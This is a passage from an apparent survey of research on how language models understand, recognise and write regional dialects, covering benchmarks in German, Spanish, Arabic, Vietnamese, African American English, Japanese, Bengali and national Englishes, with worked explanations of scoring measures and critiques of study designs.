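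The researchers then gave twelve open models 1,851 of the words and asked for a definition in standard German. The average accuracy was 4.24 per cent, and Llama-3.3 70B did best with 6.27 per cent. When the models were given a definition and asked for the dialect word, they averaged 0.56 per cent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, reached 1.51 per cent. On the same two tasks with English words and definitions, the averages were 86.9 and 58.8 per cent.

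Bui and colleagues tried adding solved examples to Llama-3.3's prompt. Ten random examples made no significant difference, but 50 examples whose spelling resembled the word in question raised accuracy on definitions from 6.27 to 9.24 per cent. They also gave 250 dictionary entries to another model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to work out rules that link dialect and standard German, such as the simplification of *bb* to *b*. With these rules in its prompt, Llama reached 8.37 per cent on definitions. Neither method made Llama significantly better at producing dialect words.

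The dictionary shows why such rules have limited use. Undoing the sound changes in *Aaweiderworschd* gives *Arbeiterwurst*, "worker's sausage", but the word means a pickled cucumber. *Schimmes*, which means hunger, has no obvious relative in standard German.

Mainz University's *Artificial intelligence struggles to understand the Mainz dialect* (2026) suggests that the scarcity of written dialect may be one cause. The test cannot show whether the models fail for that reason or simply because the words are rare. The dialect has been losing its distinctive words for decades, and no Mainz residents took the test, so some of the words may be unfamiliar to them too. The English comparison shows that the models can do the task, but equally obscure standard German words would have been a closer match. The reverse task is even stricter because it accepts only the dictionary's spelling, although people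 spell the dialect's own name both *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*. Bui and colleagues did not test commercial models, which did far better than open ones on Québec idioms.

### Spanish words in 21 countries

Most regional vocabulary consists of different words for ordinary things, such as the words for "car" across the Spanish-speaking world. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) takes its correct answers from VARILEX, a database of 934 concepts in which local linguists have marked the predominant words for each country. For "car" it lists *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. In Spain only *coche* predominates, while in Argentina *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* all do.

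Kawasaki told ten models that they came from a given country and questioned them in two formats. In one, a model says yes or no to a single word. In the other, it sees all the words for a concept and picks those it would usually use. The second format needs a score that gives partial credit but does not reward lucky overlap. The usual measure of overlap between two sets, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in both together. If *s* words are correct, the model picks *t* words, and *X* words are in both sets, then

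*J* = *X* / (*s* + *t* − *X*).

A model that picked its *t* words at random from the *N* on the list would share *st*/*N* words with the correct set on average, which gives an expected overlap of roughly

*E* = (*st*/*N*) / (*s* + *t* − *st*/*N*).

The adjusted score is (*J* − *E*) / (1 − *E*). It is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for one no better than chance.

Suppose that a model playing an Argentine picks *auto* and *carro* from the six words. One of its picks is among the three correct words, and the two sets contain four different words in all, so *J* is 1/4. Two words picked at random would share (3 × 2)/6 = 1 word with the correct set on average, which also gives 1/4, so the adjusted score is 0. If the model picks *auto* and *coche* instead, *J* is 2/3 and the adjusted score is (2/3 − 1/4) / (3/4), or about 0.56. Kawasaki sets negative scores to 0, so even blindly ticking the first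 few options on every list scores 0.137.

GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.346, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (0.334) and the open model Gemma 4 31B (0.325). Nine of the ten models did best on Spain. All ten did worst on Chile, with scores between 0.125 and 0.152.

The yes-or-no format gave different results, partly because it measures how readily a model answers yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5 per cent of the words that people in the given country use. Ministral 3 8B accepted 91 per cent of them, but it also accepted most of the wrong words. GPT-4o answered correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For six of the ten models, the country rankings in the two formats were almost unrelated.

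Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, had earlier linked such differences to the amount of digital text from each region. In a much smaller test, they had nine models answer 20 grammar questions and ten vocabulary questions as a speaker of each of seven varieties. The models identified the Spanish of Spain best. Kawasaki examined the link by estimating each country's text volume from a large collection of Spanish web pages, then running a regression for each model that related its country scores to that volume and to how much the country's vocabulary differs from Spain's. Text volume generally had the stronger association with scores on the yes-or-no questions, but vocabulary difference had the stronger association on the multiple-choice questions.

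The amount of text from a country does not fully explain the results. Equatorial Guinea has the least text, and models scored lowest on its yes-or-no questions but third highest on its multiple-choice ones. Its vocabulary is close to Spain's, so a model that picks the words used in Spain will often be right without knowing anything about Equatorial Guinea. Chile has the fourth-largest amount of text, but models scored lowest on its multiple-choice questions, and its vocabulary is among the furthest from Spain's. These are associations and do not establish causes, since the comparison covers only 21 countries and uses an estimate of the training data.

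The database may also partly explain Chile's low scores. In the test by Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly answered 24 of the 30 Chilean questions, including nine of the ten on vocabulary, but only 21 of those for Mexico and Central America. In Kawasaki's data, strong and weak models alike scored about 0.14 on Chile, although their overall averages ranged from 0.210 to 0.346. Either flawed Chilean labels or vocabulary that none of the models knows would produce that pattern. Kawasaki acknowledges that the labels may account for some of the differences between countries. The labels also treat each country as uniform.

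### Vocabulary, culture and script

Some questions about regional usage test knowledge of local life rather than words. In one from Hong Kong, a person with a doctor's appointment still has to wait two hours. One reply suggests that the emergency department would be quicker, which anyone familiar with its waiting times would recognise as a mistake. Zheng and colleagues used language models to sort the wrong answers of three models by cause. Misunderstood terms accounted for 52 to 67 per cent, and missing social or cultural knowledge for 18 to 31 per cent. The cultural share was highest for Qwen3-30B, the most accurate of the three. Tests that reword an ordinary task in dialect largely avoid the need for local knowledge, because the facts stay the same.

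The newest models still do poorly on questions that combine dialect and culture. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) had Saudi experts write 31 questions about expressions that are misleading when read literally. "May God whiten your face" is a warm thank-you, and "blue the grocery" means "dash to the shop". Human scorers gave points for each element of the correct answer and deducted points for errors. The average scores were 42.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 50.7 for Gemini 3.7, 52.6 for GPT-5.6 and 53.1 for Kimi K3. Explanations that distorted the tone or significance of a phrase made up 37 per cent of the errors, and invented facts only 11 per cent.

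These scores are low partly by design, because the researchers tried each question on a model before the experts settled the scoring, and revised or dropped any that it answered perfectly. They also do not report how well the scorers agreed, although the largest category of error depends heavily on judgement. The result shows that experts can still write Saudi questions that the best models fail, but it is weak evidence of how well the models would handle an ordinary Saudi conversation.

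Script is easier to isolate than culture because a program can convert the characters without changing the words. When Zheng and colleagues converted the Taiwanese questions from traditional to simplified characters, scores improved slightly, but the same conversion made the Hong Kong scores substantially worse. They also measured how differently GLM represented informal sentences from Hong Kong and those from the other regions. Converting the script reduced the difference from 1.215 to 0.75. Rewriting the sentences in formal standard Chinese as well reduced it to 0.11, so most of the difference came from Cantonese vocabulary and grammar. The Hong Kong score therefore largely measures knowledge of Cantonese, and DeepSeek-V3.1's 80.8 per cent shows that a general-purpose model can learn it.

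## Do models solve the same task when it is asked in dialect?

A maths problem has the same answer whether it is worded in Standard Vietnamese or in the dialect of Huế. A *parallel benchmark* contains the same questions in several varieties. If a model's score falls when only the variety changes, the wording is the likely cause.

### Lost points and flipped answers

The dialect gap is the share of the standard score that a model loses in dialect. If *S* is the score on a test, then

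*G* = (*S*(standard) − *S*(dialect)) / *S*(standard).

Faisal and colleagues defined the gap for DIALECTBENCH as the drop in score divided by the higher score. A model that falls from 80 to 76 per cent has a gap of 5 per cent, while one that falls from 40 to 36 per cent loses the same four points but has a gap of 10 per cent. Other papers report the points lost, sometimes with a percentage sign, which makes them look like relative gaps.

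An average also hides what happens to individual questions. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, therefore report the *harmful-flip rate* too, the percentage of questions that a model gets right in the standard variety and wrong in dialect. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions in both varieties, with these results:

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
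|---|---|---|
| Right in standard | 696 | 104 |
| Wrong in standard | 80 | 120 |

Accuracy falls from 80 per cent in the standard variety to 77.6 per cent in dialect, a relative drop of only 3 per cent. But in dialect the model fails on 104 questions that it answered correctly in the standard variety, a harmful-flip rate of 10.4 per cent. The drop in accuracy is much smaller because another 80 questions, or 8 per cent, went from wrong to right. The drop in percentage points always equals the harmful-flip rate minus the helpful-flip rate, here 10.4 − 8 = 2.4.

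Some answers would change after any rewording, even one in the standard variety, so a careful test includes standard paraphrases as a control. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) did this for email assistants. On questions about an email archive, four kinds of plain rewrite in standard English changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by at most half a point. Rewrites in four other varieties of English lowered it by 2.6 to 3.9 points.

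### DIALECTBENCH

Parallel tests are expensive to make, so Faisal and colleagues assembled DIALECTBENCH almost entirely from published datasets. They sorted its 281 varieties into 40 clusters, such as Arabic or Kurdish, and usually used the variety with the most data in each cluster as the reference. The ten tasks ranged from labelling parts of speech to translation. Most of the tests used mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models from 2019 and 2020 that need training on a task before they can do it.

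The training depended on the data available. In the *zero-shot* setting, the models saw examples of a task only in English and then had to do it in every other variety. Where more data existed, the researchers trained the models on the variety itself, on the cluster's reference variety or, for question answering, on one or more standard languages. The table shows how far varieties fell behind their cluster's reference variety:

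| Task | Average gap, English training only | Largest gap, English training only | Average gap, training on the cluster's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentence structure | 15.7% | 34.2% (English) | 26.4% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 6.7% | 20.9% (English) | 6.2% |
| Finding names | 22.3% | 78.2% (Kurdish) | −28.6% |
| Classifying topics | 12.5% | 60.6% (Kurdish) | −1.9% |

Training on local data did not reliably close the gaps, because some varieties had far more and better data than others. In parsing, the Arabic gap reached 93.8 per cent after local training. The negative averages mean that varieties outscored their reference, but a single cluster can produce them. For finding names in Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, the gap was −1,163 per cent. The gap is a percentage of the reference variety's score, which must have been below about 8 out of 100 to produce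 a figure that large.

The researchers also gave Mistral 7B, a chatbot-style model, two of the tasks with five English examples in the prompt. It did better than the models trained only in English and worse than those trained on data closer to the dialects tested.

DIALECTBENCH found widespread gaps but could not measure them precisely. Its texts for different varieties often came from different sources, so a low score could reflect a harder text. It found only small gaps in question answering, but the data there mainly tested accents and transcription errors. Faisal and colleagues concluded that a fair comparison needs parallel data.

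### Exam questions and reasoning problems

Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, built such a test for Arabic. They took 3,135 multiple-choice questions on 32 subjects, from anatomy to world religions, from a corrected version of MMLU, a widely used English exam for language models. Paid translators put them into the dialects of Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates, and native speakers reviewed the translations. The researchers also included the questions in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and English, and tested 19 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters:

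| Version | Average accuracy | Gap from MSA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | |
| MSA | 51.9% | |
| Emirati | 49.8% | 4% |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 6% |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 7% |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 10% |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 13% |

The models averaged 47.7 per cent across the five dialects, 8 per cent below their MSA score of 51.9 per cent, which was itself 17 per cent below their English score. The 8 per cent figure understates the effect of dialect, because random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. The models scored 26.9 points above that level in MSA and lost 4.2 of those points, or about 16 per cent, when the questions were in dialect.

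Telling a model which dialect to expect did not help. When the researchers added a phrase such as "in the Egyptian dialect" to the sentence that introduces the questions, average accuracy fell by about two points in all five dialects. Nearly half of the average drop came from two of Google's Gemma models. Gemma 3 12B lost 16 points on Syrian, while Qwen3-4B improved slightly in every dialect. In RegioZH, the Chinese test of regional usage, telling models to act as an expert in the region's language usually raised scores. Those questions depend on regional knowledge, whereas naming the dialect adds little to a question about anatomy. The Arabic test also used only one wording, and the models had to rate four options without explaining their reasoning.

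Machine translation helped more, with average accuracy rising by 5.6 points when Altakrori and colleagues translated the dialect questions into English with Google Translate. Mistral 7B gained 17.9 points and Qwen3-4B gained 27.4, while the other 17 models gained 3.6 on average. Translating the dialect questions into MSA, by way of English, added only 0.3 points. Translating the MSA questions into English raised accuracy by 5.3 points, so the benefit came mostly from the models being better at English than at Arabic.

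In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 coding, maths, logic and planning problems drawn from seven existing tests. Thirteen speakers of African American English rewrote the problems in that dialect and checked each other's work. Thirteen models averaged 59.7 per cent in standard English and 52.9 per cent in African American English, a relative drop of 11 per cent. Every model did worse in dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for all but the small Llama-3-8B.

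GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2 to 71.6 per cent when the problems were asked in dialect. Of its 141 additional mistakes, 113 were in the 240 planning problems, which ask how long a set of steps will take if some can overlap. When the prompt told GPT-4o to think step by step, the number of additional mistakes on those problems fell to 24.

Tran and colleagues had native speakers or long-term residents of six regions rewrite 400 standard Vietnamese items, producing 2,400 dialect versions. The items covered recognising emotions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage, with or without answer options. Ten models averaged 62.2 on the standard items and 2.82 points lower on the dialect versions. Scores fell by 6.17 points for dialects of the area from Quảng Bình to Huế and rose by 0.42 points for northern versions, a gain of fewer than two questions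 per model. The paper gives these differences as percentages, but they are points. The relative drops were about 4.5 per cent overall and 10 per cent for the Huế area.

In the central dialects, the average harmful-flip rate, which measures right answers that became wrong, was 6.54 per cent, but the average loss was only 3.9 points. This suggests that dialect wording also turned some wrong answers into right ones, though the comparison is approximate because one task used different scoring for the two measures.

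### Where the mistakes arise

One explanation for the gap is that dialect text is unfamiliar to the models. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token in the text. A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens at every step. For Llama-3.1-70B, the perplexity was 9.4 on ReDial's standard problems and 17.5 on the African American English versions.

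Unfamiliarity was only part of the explanation. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard problems until their perplexity exceeded that of the dialect versions, but the larger models still did better on the error-filled standard text than on the dialect. Adding grammatical features of African American English by rule also lowered performance less than the speakers' own rewriting did.

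The difference came partly from phrases that lists of dialect grammar leave out, such as "wrap it up" where the original said "encode the answer". Models also misread some problems. When one began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name, GPT-4o took this for a general statement and did not use the name. In maths problems, phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'" led models to the wrong quantity.

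In the Vietnamese test, scores fell most on questions about a passage, by 9.8 points for the Huế area compared with 4.3 for multiple-choice questions. The passage was in standard Vietnamese while the question was in dialect, so the model had to match words across two varieties.

Dialect wording may also change how a model approaches a problem. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on school maths problems. In standard English it scored about 90 per cent with or without an instruction to reason step by step. In African American English it scored 61 per cent without the instruction and 84 per cent with it. GPT-4o's planning results follow a similar pattern. One plausible explanation is that these models worked through the steps without being told to in standard English but more often went straight to an answer in dialect. If so, part of the gap can be removed simply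 by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

Lin and colleagues also tried *normalisation*, or rewriting dialect text in the standard variety, by asking models to rephrase the problem before answering it. This generally raised scores in both varieties, but dialect scores with rephrasing stayed below scores on the original standard problems without it. The longer answers also cost more to generate.

### Speech and open-ended answers

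Multiple-choice tests cover little of what people ask a chatbot to do. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) instead used translation into English, because it requires a model to interpret the whole sentence and works for both text and speech. Speakers of 20 Japanese dialects turned standard sentences into their own dialect and read them aloud. Four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters translated the transcripts. The researchers also connected each model to a speech encoder, which converts sound into numbers the model can process, and had it translate the recordings.

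They measure *robustness*, the dialect score divided by the standard score, which equals 1 − *G*. The result depends heavily on the scoring method. BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a reference translation, while BLEURT uses a trained model to score similarity in meaning. On written input, the gap was 14 to 28 per cent with BLEU but 4 to 10.5 per cent with BLEURT for the same translations.

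Spoken dialect was harder than written dialect for most combinations of model and dialect. Dialects that were difficult in text were usually difficult in speech too, with a correlation of 0.85 for BLEU and 0.91 for BLEURT. Tsugaru and Akita, both from the north of Japan's main island, were among the hardest. Training on dialect recordings generally improved robustness on dialects left out of training, and training the speech encoder as well improved it further.

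The speech figures are less certain than those for text. The corpus had no recordings of the standard sentences, so the researchers used a computer voice for them. The comparison is therefore also between synthetic and human speech, and the models did better on some dialects than on the synthetic standard speech. Another source of uncertainty is that GPT-4o wrote the reference translations.

A weak model can also have a high robustness ratio. LLM-jp's speech version was more robust than Llama's on the same sentences (0.78 against 0.70), but its dialect translations had a lower BLEU score (0.16 against 0.21). Similarly, in the Vietnamese test, Vistral-7B lost only 1.5 points on average in dialect, but it scored 51 per cent in the standard variety, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4o.

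Free-form answers have no answer key, so Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, compared each model's answer to a dialect question with its answer to the standard version. They gave 19 open models 400 questions in standard Bengali and nine dialects, and the models answered all of them in standard Bengali. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each pair of answers from 0 to 10, giving the most weight to whether the model had understood the dialect question. People rechecked the low-confidence scores. Average scores ranged from 5.44 for the Chittagong dialect to 7.68 for the Tangail dialect. "What is…?" questions scored lowest, averaging 5.68, compared with 7.60 for questions that asked for a name or a number.

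These scores rank dialects, but they do not measure how much worse a model performs in dialect. A model loses no points if its answers to both versions are equally wrong, and it might score below 10 even if it answered the same standard question twice, so 5.44 does not mean a loss of 46 per cent. An answer mainly in another script automatically scored zero, which may explain some of the very low results, such as Mistral 7B's average of 2.26.

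### Writing the dialect questions

Human translators can produce wording that no list of rules contains, but they also change more than the dialect. Altakrori and colleagues told their translators not to exaggerate dialect features. A check still found that some Emirati versions leaned towards Saudi words and that some Syrian translators had conveyed the idea instead of the text, so both sets were revised again. In the Vietnamese test, reviewers judged that 72 per cent of the rewrites fully kept the meaning, 21 per cent partly did, and 6.5 per cent did not. The last figure is larger than the average loss of 2.82 points, so faulty rewrites could explain some of the Vietnamese gap if any remained in the final test.

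People who rewrite a text in dialect may also make it more conversational. ReDial's originals are mostly terse exam problems, and it has no conversational version in standard English for comparison, so some of its gap may come from informality. Some evidence suggests that this part is small. When Chen and colleagues rewrote requests in casual standard English, GPT-5.6 Terra did not do significantly worse on any of their three tests.

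Converting text into dialect by rule is inexpensive and repeatable, and it can leave names and numbers unchanged. The best-known tool for English, Multi-VALUE, applies grammatical features that linguists have documented for each variety, but its coverage is limited. Gupta and colleagues found that for four of five dialects it could process only 11.6 per cent of the problems in one coding test. Rules can also understate the drop in performance because they miss whole phrases, as the ReDial experiments showed. They can overstate it when a program applies every possible feature, since few people write that way. Chen and colleagues ran Multi-VALUE at its highest density and describe the result as a stress test, not a sample of how anyone writes.

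Rewriting tests with a language model is also cheap, and the results usually sound more natural than rule-made versions. For EnDive, Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o three example sentences per dialect and had it rewrite 12 English tests in African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Colloquial Singapore English. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 rewrites at 6.02 or more out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. Other language models almost always chose GPT-4o's versions over the rule-made ones, which the native speakers did not rate.

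In EnDive, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0 per cent in standard English and 80.9 per cent in African American English, a relative drop of 7 per cent. About 90 per cent of that drop came from three of the 12 tests. One of the three asks which person or thing a pronoun refers to. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 82 per cent on it in standard English and between 54 and 55 per cent in four of the five dialects. Dialects with such different grammars are unlikely to cause nearly identical drops, so GPT-4o, which rewrote the questions in dialect, may have damaged them by changing the names or pronouns they depend on.

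Some of EnDive's reversals are also artefacts. On one coding test, DeepSeek-V3 did 12 points better in African American English than in standard English when told to reason step by step, but only because the instruction lowered its standard English score from 86 to 74 per cent and left its dialect score almost unchanged.

GPT-4o wrote the questions, graded their fluency and was one of the five models in the first version of the test. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models in the published version. The Bengali study has a similar overlap, since Gemma 3 27B drafted most of the dialect questions and then ranked first. In that study, however, native speakers corrected every draft, and another model finished only 0.01 points behind.

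### Scoring text that has no fixed spelling

The scoring problem is greatest when the dialect is the output. English translations of Japanese dialect have a fixed spelling, but a perfect translation into Chittagonian can share few exact words with the reference because its spelling is not fixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) compared automatic scores with human judgements of translations from English into two Swiss German dialects, and found that existing measures could not cope with variation in spelling. Retraining the measures on such variation helped, but left a lot of room for improvement.

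Sami and colleagues found the same in Bengali, where people write the phrase for "does not feel good" as either one word or three. On 1,238 translations into five dialects, BLEU averaged 30 out of 100, while two language models acting as judges gave more than 8 out of 10. To see which was closer to human opinion, the researchers had native speakers score 125 of the translations. They compared the scores with a *concordance coefficient*,

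*ρ*c = 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂ / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²),

where *ρ* is the ordinary correlation and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores. It reaches 1 only when the two sets are identical, so a measure that ranks translations well but scores them all too low does badly.

BLEU's coefficient was 0.065, compared with 0.506 for the better judge, Gemma 3 27B. Most of that difference comes from the scale, because the ordinary correlations were much closer, at 0.40 for BLEU and 0.52 for Gemma. BLEU is therefore a poor measure of how good a dialect translation is, and only a rough indicator of which of two translations is better.

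The judges were not reliable either. Gemma's agreement with people was 0.73 for the Mymensingh dialect but 0.19 for Noakhali, based on only 25 translations each. When a translation spelled the Noakhali word for "one" differently from the reference, a native speaker gave it full marks, but Gemma gave it 7 out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B gave it 6. Measuring how well a model writes a dialect that has no standard spelling still requires native speakers to check at least a sample.

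### Why the gaps differ

The studies that scored answers as right or wrong, or close to it, give these gaps on a common scale:

| Study | Varieties | Standard | Dialect | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | African American English, 13 models | 59.7 | 52.9 | 11% |
| Altakrori and colleagues | Five Arabic dialects, 19 models | 51.9 | 47.7 | 8% |
| Gupta and colleagues | African American English, DeepSeek-V3 | 87.0 | 80.9 | 7% |
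| Tran and colleagues | Six Vietnamese dialect groups, ten models | 62.2 | 59.4 | 4.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four varieties of English, GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3% |

This table does not show that Vietnamese dialects are easier than Arabic ones, because the tasks and models also differ. Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they suggest that distance from the standard matters a great deal. Tran and colleagues measured the perplexity of each dialect version relative to its standard original, using a small Qwen model:

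| Dialect group | Relative perplexity | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.42 |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| Đà Nẵng to Bình Thuận | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Thanh Hóa | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| Quảng Bình to Huế | 3.33 | 6.17 |

The loss rises almost perfectly in step with perplexity. Written Vietnamese is close to the northern variety, which explains why northern versions caused no loss. Arabic and Bengali show a similar pattern. Of the five Arabic dialects, Moroccan shared the fewest words with MSA and scored lowest, though the match is not exact, since Saudi shared the most words but came third. The Chittagong dialect scored lowest in Bengali, and *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) describes it as only partly intelligible to speakers of the standard.

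The choice of questions also affects the size of the gap. An exam contains many technical terms that Arabic speakers take from MSA in any dialect, which probably makes the Arabic gap smaller than it would be in conversation. Other researchers deliberately chose difficult material. Tran and colleagues favoured sentences containing words that differ between regions. Gupta and colleagues removed every rewrite with a BLEU score of 0.7 or more against the original. This excluded more than half of the Indian English versions in eight of the 12 tests, but less than 2 per cent of the Jamaican ones in ten of them, so EnDive's Indian English results cover only the more heavily altered sentences.

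### Larger and newer models

Larger models usually answer more dialect questions correctly, but their performance gap between dialect and the standard language does not always shrink. In the Vietnamese test, the relative gap fell from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 4 per cent for the 7-billion one, and was just over 1 per cent for GPT-4o. In Arabic, the 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 scored 55.3 per cent in dialect, with a relative gap of 6 per cent from MSA. The 70-billion version scored 67.2 per cent, with a gap of 5 per cent, but it made 12 per cent more mistakes in dialect than in MSA, while the smaller version made 9 per cent more.

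In Bengali, GPT-OSS 120B scored lower than GPT-OSS 20B (8.20 against 8.70), and Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter version scored lower than its 32-billion one. Most of both differences came from the Chittagong dialect, where GPT-OSS 20B scored 8.32 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 5.12. The scoring method may be partly responsible, since a larger model's dialect answer has to match a better answer in standard Bengali.

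Models trained to reason at length before answering lose less performance when a task is asked in dialect. On ReDial, OpenAI's o1 scored 89.2 per cent in standard English and 86.6 per cent in African American English, a relative drop of 3 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-4o. Even so, o1 made about a quarter more mistakes in African American English.

Newer models still have a gap. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 400 questions about an email archive, 50 conversations in which it had to use software tools, and 90 office tasks involving email. The table shows its accuracy in standard English and the change in points for each rewording:

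| Wording of the request | Email questions | Tool conversations | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard English | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Standard English, indirect request | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |

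All four losses on the email questions were statistically significant, but only three of the eight losses on the other two tests were. Those two tests are small, and the researchers did not adjust their significance levels for the number of comparisons. On the email questions, the search step found the right message only 0.9 points less often for the dialect versions, so most of the loss arose when the model read the message and answered.

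Rewording reduced accuracy most when a request contained two or more questions. Dialect versions of these requests turned 5.4 per cent of previously correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.9 per cent for questions that depended on earlier messages in a thread. In the tool conversations and office tasks, an indirect request in standard English, which hints at what the writer wants instead of stating it, lowered performance more than any of the dialects did. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures on these indirect requests came from leaving out actions it should have taken.

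## Can models recognise a variety and reply in it?

The dialect gap measures only whether a model's answers are correct, but in conversation the variety of the reply matters too. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Egyptian Arabic may want an answer in Egyptian Arabic. To give one, the model has to recognise the variety and write in it, and it can fail at both even when it fully understands the message.

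### Naming a variety of English

*DialectLLM*, first released as MDial, tests whether models can recognise nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. Its researchers, from Amazon and KAIST in South Korea, first listed how each variety differs from standard American English. For grammar they used eWAVE, a database compiled by linguists that covers 235 features across 77 varieties. No such database exists for vocabulary and spelling, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 searched the web for candidate differences and Claude Sonnet 4 filtered out the doubtful ones.

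Native linguists, or three native speakers where no linguist was available, then rated how common each feature is, from 1 (absent) to 4 (pervasive). The rating set the chance of using the feature in a conversation: 100 per cent for a 4, 60 per cent for a 3, 30 per cent for a 2 and zero for a 1. "Ring" for "call" got a 3 in British English, because British people say both.

Next, language models wrote conversations between a user and an assistant in standard American English, each built around a word that differs between varieties. The models then rewrote every conversation in the other eight varieties, applying the grammatical rules one at a time because they otherwise tended to revert to American grammar. In the Irish version of a request about a messy linen closet, "hot press" replaced "linen closet". An earlier tool had kept "closet" and made the user say "thou", which Irish annotators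 considered archaic.

The researchers had to correct many errors. Models gave Australians "aubergine" instead of "eggplant", Filipinos British spellings instead of American ones, and Canadians "organise" instead of "organize", although Canadian spelling is otherwise mostly British. New groups of native speakers then compared the conversations in six varieties with those from the earlier tool, and preferred the new ones in about 99 per cent of pairs. The speakers did not compare the new conversations with real people's messages.

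The benchmark contains about 54,000 conversations of one, two, four or eight turns, which yield more than 97,000 questions. It has two tasks: naming the variety, and picking the reply that fits the user's variety from several candidates. The researchers tested 17 models, all from 2025. The best scored around 70 per cent on average, while the small Qwen3-8B scored about a third. Random guessing among nine varieties would score 11 per cent.

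No model averaged 40 per cent on Canadian English. The table shows how four of the larger models labelled Canadian conversations:

| Model | Labelled Canadian | Labelled American |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15% | 69% |

Models also tended to mistake Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. Canadian English may be especially hard because few of its features are unique. For example, "colour" suggests Britain and "organize" suggests the United States, and only the two together suggest Canada.

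### How much evidence a short text contains

*DialectLLM* gives the example of a shopper who asks an assistant to buy medium red pants. The word means underwear to a British shopper and trousers to an American, and the request doesn't show which variety the shopper speaks. A conversation can therefore have several dialect labels, as an Arabic tweet can. One-turn conversations often had more than one label, while eight-turn conversations almost always had only one.

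Small models nevertheless did better on the short conversations. They usually guessed American or British English, and one of those was often an acceptable answer for a short text. When users' messages included dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than a program that always answered "British". A model can therefore score well on short texts by guessing the best-known varieties.

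Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on similar conversations built around different words raised its accuracy on one-turn conversations from about 30 to about 90 per cent. Most of these conversations therefore contained enough evidence for a correct answer, suggesting that the model's earlier errors came largely from missing knowledge. But the training and test conversations were generated by the same rules, so the model may partly have learned those rules.

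Its performance on real text was more modest. On passages from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 38.9 to 58.3 per cent across six varieties, after the researchers had removed passages that were too short or contained no dialect features. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would answer "unsure", because the model must always name a variety.

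The second task doesn't test writing either. A model that can pick the Irish reply from a list may still answer an Irish user in American English.

### Why a model may understand a dialect but not write it

To understand a dialect message, a model only has to work out what it means, and the surrounding words help. Writing in the dialect requires it to keep choosing dialect forms over standard forms that have the same meaning and are usually more common in its training data. Each standard word it writes also makes further standard words more likely, since the model predicts each word from those before it.

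Variable spelling can also lead a model to write a standard word instead of a dialect one. Suppose a model gives a dialect word a probability of 0.55 and its standard equivalent 0.45. If the dialect word has two common spellings, its probability might be split into 0.30 and 0.25, while the standard word has one fixed spelling and keeps its 0.45. A system that always took the likeliest option would then write the standard word every time, even though the model gives the dialect word a higher probability overall.

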